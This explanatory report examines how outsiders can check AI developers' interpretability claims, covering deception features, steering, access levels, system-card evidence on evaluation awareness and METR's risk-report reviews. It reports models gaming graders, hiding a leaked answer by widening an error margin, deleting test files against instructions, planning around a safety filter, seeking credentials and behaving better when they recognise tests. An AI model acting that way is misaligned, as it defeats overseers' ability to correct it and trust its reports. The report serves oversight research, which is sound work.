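# Outside review of AI developers' interpretability claims

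## What an interpretability claim rests on and what a reviewer could check

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Researchers can record the numbers between layers and look for patterns that match something a person would recognise, such as a language, a city or an intention to mislead. Companies that build the most capable models publish such findings, and some now cite them as evidence that a model is safe.

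Outsiders can rarely check these findings. Many of the companies sell access to a model's answers but keep its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves, private. Anyone who wants to check a claim about the inside of such a model needs the company's permission. Government institutes, evaluation organisations under contract and academics have all sought that permission, with mixed success. What their review can prove depends on how much they see and on exactly what the company has claimed.

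### A feature that stayed silent

In a hypothetical test, a developer has its new model play a purchasing agent that has overspent its budget and must report to a manager. The developer writes that the model's "deception" feature did not activate at any point in the test, and concludes that the model is not inclined to deceive people.

This claim is based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A real model produces thousands of them at each layer for each fragment of text, but three are enough for this example: h = (2, −1, 0.5).

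The simplest way to read activations is a probe. A researcher collects activations from texts in which the model lies and texts in which it is honest, then fits a small classifier that separates the two groups. If the fitted weights are w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score for the example is w · h = 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. The researcher also chooses a cut-off and counts any score above it as a detection.

A feature dictionary works the other way round, with no concept chosen in advance. It is a learned list of directions in activation space, each meant to stand for one concept, and researchers usually make it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features at a time. In the basic version, feature i has the value

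fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and the rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value fᵢ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is large when the rebuilt activation is inaccurate, and the second is large when many features are active at once. The names come afterwards: a person, or more often another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature takes high values and writes a label such as "deception".

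A feature is therefore "silent" exactly when fᵢ equals zero. If the deception feature has the same weights as the probe above and b = −2, its value is max(0, 1.6 − 2) = 0. The feature is silent even though the activation points partly in its direction, because 1.6 is below the threshold of 2 that training happened to set.

Probes and dictionaries only show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour. To test whether the pattern helps cause the behaviour, researchers steer the model. They replace h with h + αd, which adds or removes some amount of a direction d, and check whether the model acts differently.

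The developer's claim can fail in four ways. The developer may have examined a different model from the one it released (the identity question). It may not have done the computation as reported (the computation question). The feature may not mean what its label says (the label question). The conclusion about safety may not follow even if everything else is true (the conclusion question).

### Identity: is it the released model?

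Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change significantly during a 20-day outside evaluation, so evaluators may end up testing a version too different from the one customers get. The product also includes standing instructions, tools and safety filters, so a measurement of the model alone may not hold for the whole product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for systematic outside audits of AI companies, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions end.

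Even a review of exactly the released version can miss serious risks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, long before release. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of a finished version could not have caught it. So a reviewer has to ask which version the claim covers and whether that is the version that matters.

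### Computation: did the developer do what it reported?

The purchasing test involves dozens of choices, such as which layer to read, which fragments of the conversation to include, how many times to run the scenario and what to do with odd results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, reports that its sparse-autoencoder measurements come from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, because computing power was limited. Readers who know this can allow for it, but readers told only that a feature "stayed silent" cannot tell whether the developer looked at one layer or all of them.

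Honest mistakes are common enough to matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists some that outsiders can find by repeating a test in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): errors in the original code, results that change a lot when the wording changes slightly, biased scoring, and settings such as the randomness of the model's output. Selective reporting is harder to catch. If the developer ran the scenario forty times and described only the thirty runs in which the feature read zero, readers of the published claim could not know about the other ten.

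### Label: does the feature mean "deception"?

The invented example has a fairly close real counterpart. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile faction and wins more easily by lying about it. They wrote a fake history of play, gave the model the leader's role at the decisive moment, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

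They then looked inside the models, using published feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, two families of models whose weights anyone can download. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The group also tried steering Llama by turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a banana feature with the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

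DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, some models played only two games, and a different dictionary might contain a better feature. They also found that features taken together, without using their labels, separated replies that went along with insider trading from replies that refused. But the features that best separated the replies had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", which suggests that they may have tracked the subject of the reply rather than its honesty. The study is still a strong warning about the silent-feature claim, because a developer who relied on the deception labels would have reported that those features were silent while the model lied.

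Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seemed to indicate reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these features. The paper gives a possible mathematical explanation, which is that training for sparsity tends to keep stable, simple patterns, such as a recurring cue word, and lose the more varied patterns that make up the behaviour itself. If the same holds for deception, a feature could respond to talk *about* lying and miss a plain, well-phrased lie.

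The dictionary may not be the right tool. On Gemma-2-27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared lie detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features with detectors built on raw activations. The sparse-autoencoder detectors did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets, and somewhat better in one setting where deception was mixed up with harmful requests. A reviewer might reasonably ask why the developer reported the feature and not a probe, or whether it tried both.

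### Conclusion: does silence show that the model is safe?

Suppose the feature does track deception to some degree. How much silence is worth then depends on how often the feature misses. Let p be the probability of deception before the test, m the share of deceptive runs in which the feature stays silent, and a the share of honest runs in which it comes on anyway. After a silent run the probability of deception is

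p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

With p = 10%, a = 5% and m = 50%, silence lowers the probability from 10% to about 5.5%. With m = 90%, silence lowers it only to about 9.5%. The argument depends on m, which nobody knows how to measure well.

Measuring a detector's miss rate requires examples that are certainly deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not have them. All three work at Google DeepMind, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the method. The main concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone in order to get something. Many supposed examples have simpler explanations. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be producing a learned response, without trying to make them believe anything. A model placed in a fictional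 plot may be playing a part. Some prompts also appear to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie could be sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues think is sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. Researchers could also train models to deceive on purpose, or collect cases from ordinary use. Smith and colleagues think each approach is worth pursuing. They also expect most to run into similar problems, but are less confident about this.

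The purchasing test has another gap that better labels would not fix. The model may have had no reason to deceive in that scenario, or it may have recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaved accordingly. In either case, the feature could be accurate and have been truly inactive, but the test would not support the conclusion about ordinary use.

### How far into the model a reviewer can see

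Discussions of outside review use three terms from software testing. A reviewer with black-box access can send the model inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of each possible next word or some activations. White-box access gives the reviewer access to everything, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would affect the output), and lets the reviewer train the model further.

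Charnock and colleagues count further training on the reviewer's own data as grey-box access, while the earlier paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, discussed below, counts it as white-box. For interpretability claims, this distinction matters less than the one Bucknall and Trager (2023) draw in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* between inspecting activations and modifying them. A reviewer who can only inspect activations could confirm that the deception feature was inactive, but could not test whether it affects the model's behaviour, because that requires steering, and steering requires permission to modify activations.

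None of this helps much without documents. A reviewer needs the prompts, the dictionary and the code, as well as the model, to repeat the purchasing test. Even a reviewer with full white-box access has to take someone's word that the weights they were given are the ones customers are using.

### Four ways of reviewing

Reviewers' use of their access varies as much as the access itself. Four kinds of review would give very different results if applied to the silent feature.

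| Kind of review | What the reviewer needs | What it could settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the unredacted report | Internal documents | Whether the evidence, as described, supports the conclusion | Whether the description is accurate |
| Questioning staff | Time with the people who did the work | Why they chose that layer, what they discarded, what they doubt | Whatever staff do not know or do not tell |
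| Rerunning the developer's analysis | The model's activations, the dictionary, prompts and code | Whether the feature reads zero on the reported texts | Whether the feature tracks deception |
| Running new tests on the internals | The right to inspect and, for steering, to modify activations | Whether the feature comes on during other lies, and whether steering it changes anything | Whether the tests resemble real use |

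Reading and questioning take few resources and can be surprisingly effective at exposing weak reasoning, but both depend on the developer's candour. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that reflect how much an auditor must trust the company, from relying heavily on what it provides at the low end to being able to rule out significant deception by it at the top. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the upper two not yet feasible.

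The Frontier Model Forum instead divides the field by purpose. A confirmatory assessment checks whether the developer's own evaluation was sound. Assessors can repeat the tests (replication), examine whether they measure what they claim to measure (methodology review), or trace the reasoning from results to the safety conclusion (holistic review). In a robustness assessment, assessors examine the same safety claim with methods they choose, including deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards. The Forum also includes supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or labour but don't really check anything.

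Three of the four kinds of review in the table are thus confirmatory, and new tests on the internals are a form of robustness assessment. A methodology reviewer can ask whether the "deception" feature is a valid measure, and a holistic reviewer can object that the developer has treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Forum itself lists as a flaw. But settling whether the label is right mostly takes data from new tests, which neither review produces. A careful replication might even do harm, since it would add an outsider's endorsement to an accurate reading of a mislabelled feature.

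The evaluation organisation Transluce describes a current example of confirmatory review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In a six-week project, its staff are to work on site at OpenAI and judge how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of the argument that outsiders need access to a model's internals. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had been limited to black-box access and a little documentation.

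Their central point is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does, because a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try. Auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and their guesses miss rare failures and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a model to explain its decisions does not help either, because its explanations often don't match how it reached those decisions.

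White-box access gives auditors more methods. They can use gradients to search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, and they can perturb activations directly to find failures that are hard to trigger with text. Further training on a few examples can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Interpretability is another of these methods. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations.

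The inactive feature in the purchasing test is much weaker evidence than the flattery result, because it shows only that one detector failed to find the information. In the flattery case, the information is missing from the model's internals altogether.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They do not claim that any of this is enough. They concede that interpretability methods are imperfect and warn that a poor audit can be worse than none because it creates unearned trust.

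Giving reviewers access to a model can still be useful despite the failures in interpretability methods found by DeLeeuw and by Ma. Doubts about these methods are not new, and researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager in 2023 disagreed about whether interpretability would ever become reliable enough for evaluations. But reviewers can also use access for attacks and further training, which do not depend on feature labels. Access also helps them find bad labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues could expose the ones they found only because they had the internals of Gemma and Llama, whereas on a closed model only the developer could have done so.

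### Why developers refuse more

Developers most readily cite theft as a reason to limit outside access. Apollo Research, in its summary of the Casper paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, calls it a serious concern that someone with access to the weights could steal, publish or misuse them. Smaller leaks matter too. Charnock and colleagues note that a reviewer can work out parts of a model's architecture from next-word probabilities alone, that versions without safety training could help an attacker, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising reviewers also takes staff time and may delay a release.

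In negotiations in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sought editorial restrictions on evaluators' reports, chiefly to protect trade secrets, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which cites a Reuters investigation. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole texts. Anthropic acknowledged that it reserves the right to approve reports by organisations it has not worked with before.

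Casper and colleagues think the security problem has workable solutions. Reviewers could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. They add that employees who move to a rival probably carry away more secrets than auditors would. But they say developers have another motive for limiting access, which security measures would not remove. A deep audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, damaging the company's reputation and possibly creating legal liability. They expected developers to keep limiting access unless the law required them to grant it.

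Access has widened since, though not evidently because of any such duty. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would host staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months looking at training, evaluations and internal use, with the right to explain the limits of their work publicly. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that this fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

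By early December the dispute had moved to how much access Apollo was getting. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen said that this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give, and that discussions were continuing.

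## Interpretability evidence in system cards and which outsiders examined it

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic first used interpretability methods in a system card in September 2025, for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Several of its later cards also use them, mostly to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

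### Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the recognition of tests

Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. One set consisted of 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model mentioned a test in more than 80% of its replies and took no harmful action in any of them. The good results could reflect how the model normally behaves, or it could have behaved well because it had noticed the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes an attempt to distinguish between these explanations by examining the model's activations.

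Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the honeypots, the feature whose value rose most between the two versions was labeled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests cannot explain the rise. But of the other nine features in the top ten, only "machine-generated text" has an obvious link to artificial scenarios. The rest include word fragments, document formatting and colons in computer data. A language model wrote most of the labels, but Anthropic staff wrote the labels for "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". Readers get only a few sample texts for each feature, which is not enough to look for counterexamples.

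The team then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from the dictionary. The team computed each of the other four by subtracting the activations for one phrase from those for its opposite, such as "a real scenario" from "a fictional scenario".

| Test set | Replies that mention a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions with awareness suppressed |
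|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | More than 80% | 0 | 8–9% at most; 0–5% for most directions |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same size as the dictionary features, had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned tests and led to no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the harmful actions did not come simply from disturbing the model. The control is less convincing for the four phrase-based directions, which the team had not scaled to the same size.

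Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model is also genuinely better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Without any steering, Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots. The evidence for partial dependence is fairly strong, but the evidence that the problem is small is weaker. The 8–9% figure is only the largest effect that these 14 directions produced, at strengths the team adjusted by hand, and another direction might have had a larger one. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4.

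Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic gives this as a possible explanation for one transcript in which the model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes before such an action. Without steering, the features only weakly predicted harmful behaviour across 1,000 replies from the earlier version.

Another of the card's experiments needs much less access. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had published a way to exaggerate the difference between two models. At each word, researchers take the scores that the new model gives to every possible next word and push them further from the old model's scores:

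amplified = new + α · (new − old).

With α = 1, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 identified honeypots as tests more often than the ordinary model, and often earlier in its reply. An outside reviewer with grey-box access to both models' next-word scores could repeat this comparison without seeing any activations.

The internal findings had some effect on Anthropic's conclusions. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing, but it still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems released so far. Anthropic writes that it clearly labels third-party evaluations, and it lists tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research under a separate heading, but the interpretability section has no such label.

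### Claude Opus 4.6: when the model stops mentioning tests

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe the content of an activation in words. Attribution graphs show how internal features influence one another and the final output.

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic warned against treating this as an improvement, in a passage of the system card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Further analysis by Anthropic staff and outsiders suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. If so, counting these mentions is a poor measure of how often a model recognises a test, and researchers need a way to detect recognition that the model doesn't express.

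### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's main attempt to describe a model's activations in words. The method uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the activation reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the original activation.

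1. Researchers run the model under study on a text and record one activation, h, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in the place of a word, and the verbaliser writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description and produces an estimate, ĥ.
4. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that favours descriptions leading to smaller errors.

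The team scores the result by comparing the error with the spread of activations around their average, h̄:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The activation in the purchasing example was h = (2, −1, 0.5). If the average activation is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstructor produces (1.5, −0.5, 0.1), the squared error is 0.66 and the squared distance from h to the average is 2.25, so this activation scores 1 − 0.66/2.25, or about 0.71. (The real method first rescales every activation to length 1.) The autoencoders in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a substantial part of each activation is missing from its description.

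A fresh copy of the model has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, so as a verbaliser it writes nonsense. The team therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the source texts, and began by training both models on those summaries. This step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

A description can score highly and still be false. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge does not require the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. In practice the head start and a penalty during training keep the text readable, but the descriptions still contain false statements. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king who does not appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs over several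 neighbouring words is more likely to be true, so the team reads the descriptions for repeated themes.

Some descriptions led to findings that the team could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies untranslated. That is about the best confirmation a description can get, because the faulty data exist whether or not the method works. An outside reviewer would need access to the training data as well as the model to confirm the description in the same way.

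The team also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that the planned rhyme was "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction, which changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm, since nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changes in the expected direction. It detected awareness more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This check is sensible, but a tool that merely reacted to artificial-looking text would also pass it. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in supposed reasoning features, many of which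 responded to a few associated words.

Outsiders can examine the method itself. Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, and a researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related design. Neither the release nor Chalnev's work lets outsiders check a particular description of what Claude was representing.

### Claude Mythos Preview: the rates and their limits

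In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes a much larger internal investigation than Sonnet 4.5's, and its main figures on evaluation awareness came from an activation verbaliser.

The researchers took transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user and invents difficult situations, and removed those that openly mentioned testing. They applied the verbaliser just before Mythos Preview replied and graded the resulting descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not mention a test. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, puts these turns at about 6.5% of the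 total, which leaves roughly 1% in which the model was aware of a test and mentioned it.

For comparison, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of programming sessions inside the company. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, and the model mentioned a test in none of them. The rate in the audits was more than 20 times higher, but the audits included threats of shutdown and discoveries of wrongdoing, which ordinary programming rarely involves. Anthropic accepts that false detections might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A reviewer with access to the verbaliser could test this by running it on real high-stakes conversations.

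The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, which agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy and illustrates its findings with four examples that both methods flagged. Those examples are the most convincing, but they provide little evidence about the many turns on which the methods disagreed.

Anthropic gives a different figure in the card's summary, where it writes that the model privately considers the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. It calls this low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The 29% probably refers to conversation branches. An automated auditor can rewind a conversation and try something else, and each attempt counts as a branch. The detailed section reports that 71.3% of branches show no unspoken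 awareness, which leaves 28.7% that do. It also reports that a majority of full transcripts contain some awareness, although some of these end with a "debrief" that discusses the evaluation openly. Someone who read only the summary would think that under a third of transcripts contain it.

#### What silence meant in two episodes

Anthropic has also cited inactive features as evidence about a real incident. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Features related to cheating, and later to avoiding suspicion, were active after the answer appeared. No concerning feature was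 active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident.

In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, although it had been told not to modify any test files. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader for about 10% of the transcript's text fragments, but the researchers found no active feature for awareness of a grader. This time Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the dictionary might be too small to contain the relevant feature.

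The absence of a relevant signal was treated as evidence of innocence in the database episode but as a gap in the tool in the deletion episode. Both readings may be correct, and an accidental search fits the rest of the transcript. But readers do not know how often the dictionary misses a concept that is present, so they cannot judge how much weight the absence of a signal deserves.

#### Did the model know it was doing something wrong?

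Anthropic writes in the summary that internal evidence indicates earlier versions were aware they were being deceptive in the few cases where they tried to hide rule-breaking. Its detailed account is more cautious about what appears to be one of these cases. A safety filter had blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a way round the block. According to Anthropic, the features showed that the model was getting round a check, but not that it considered this wrong. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate.

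The steering experiments are another reason to be cautious about feature labels. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Turning down a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching. Turning it up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A reviewer who tested only one direction or one strength could misjudge what such a feature does.

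The company also repeated the main Sonnet 4.5 experiment with three new directions for evaluation awareness. Harmful behaviour in the audits increased moderately but stayed below the unsteered rates of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the increase came from helping users with misuse, and deception hardly changed.

#### The weight of the internal evidence

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained by almost every available measure. Most of those measures concern behaviour. The company used evidence from the model's internals mainly to judge how far to trust the behavioural tests and to explain incidents it had already noticed. Many of the analyses used earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour they illustrate may not represent the final version.

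Internal methods were also part of a 24-hour check before staff could use the model widely. The check, which included audits with evaluation awareness suppressed, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. It also missed the most concerning behaviour, which was discovered only during later, monitored use inside the company.

The outside alignment testers had less access. Anthropic describes one set of tests in which they could see all of the model's written reasoning, but mentions no access to activations. In these tests, the model never sabotaged safety research unprompted. But the findings came with a warning that the model could probably recognise the tests without saying so, and that it was difficult to know whether it acted on this. Anthropic's steering experiments addressed that question, so access to them, or permission to run similar ones, would have let the testers examine the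 main doubt about their result. Andon Labs, which ran a simulated business competition, had access only to an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic said it regretted being unable to provide the final one.

### The cards from Mythos 5 onwards

Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about graders, and notes that the model does not always put either into words.

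According to a summary of that card by Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, about 24% of training episodes on programming tasks with a strong opportunity to game the grader showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model tried to exploit it. The 24% figure is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 7.6%, because it counts whole training episodes instead of single turns, covers tasks with a high risk of such behaviour, and concerns graders more narrowly than tests in general.

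Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. According to the card, Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Any weakness in the evidence about Fable 5 therefore also weakens the argument about Opus 5.

With Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was based on observed behaviour rather than a finding from the model's activations.

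The table sets the internal evidence in four of the cards beside examples of the outside evidence they cite.

| Card | Internal methods | Main internal finding | Outside evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Feature dictionary, steering | Suppressing awareness raised harmful actions from 0 to at most 8–9% on honeypots | Tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| Opus 4.6 | Activation oracles, attribution graphs, features | The model often recognises tests without saying so | Outside analysis that pointed the same way |
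| Mythos Preview | Activation verbaliser, features, probes, steering | Awareness in 7.6% of audit turns; unspoken awareness in about 0.3% of turns in real use | Alignment tests with access to written reasoning |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Interpretability analyses of reckless actions and awareness | The model is aware that some of its actions are transgressive | Gray Swan's benchmark for resistance to hidden malicious instructions |

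### What a reader can challenge from the text

Mowshowitz reviews each new card in detail, and his posts show what a critic can do without access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's risk decisions ultimately come down to "vibes". For example, the company gathers a lot of data on biological risks, but he wants to know what result would have crossed the next threshold. Anyone who reads carefully can raise this objection to the reasoning, and can scrutinize the mismatch over the 29% figure in the Mythos Preview card in the same way.

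Mowshowitz disagrees most clearly with Anthropic's decision that the new model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. METR had access to internal data for that estimate, so much of the objection's strength comes from what another outsider had seen. He cites no comparable outside estimate on alignment, where he tentatively agrees that the risk is low.

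In his earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz predicted that future Opus models would become better at recognising tests but mention them less. Outsiders can check how often models mention tests. Anthropic reports that in outside alignment tests, Mythos Preview, which is not an Opus model, mentioned a possible test 12% of the time, against 0% for Opus 4.6. Silent recognition is much harder to check. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that it was not yet distorting the results much, but he could not rerun the steering experiments behind that judgement. Readers also cannot look for harmless texts that activate a "strategic manipulation" feature, or test other steering strengths.

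### How far Anthropic relies on its own tools

The verbaliser can invent details, but in the Mythos Preview card Anthropic regards consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several text fragments, as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

The company also used the feature dictionary to monitor training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, periodically sampled training transcripts, and flagged any in which a feature's highest value was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups with an uninteresting cause, such as the model just reading about the concept. They then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for the grading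 criteria. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way, but it never used the feature values as a direct training signal.

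## METR's reviews of developers' risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. It discloses an unusual amount about its reviews, including what it asked for, what it received and what Anthropic could remove before publication. One of the reports relies partly on interpretability, so METR's review of it is a rare chance to see how much of a developer's interpretability claims an outsider has checked.

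### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of "sabotage" by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own initiative, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument depended on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

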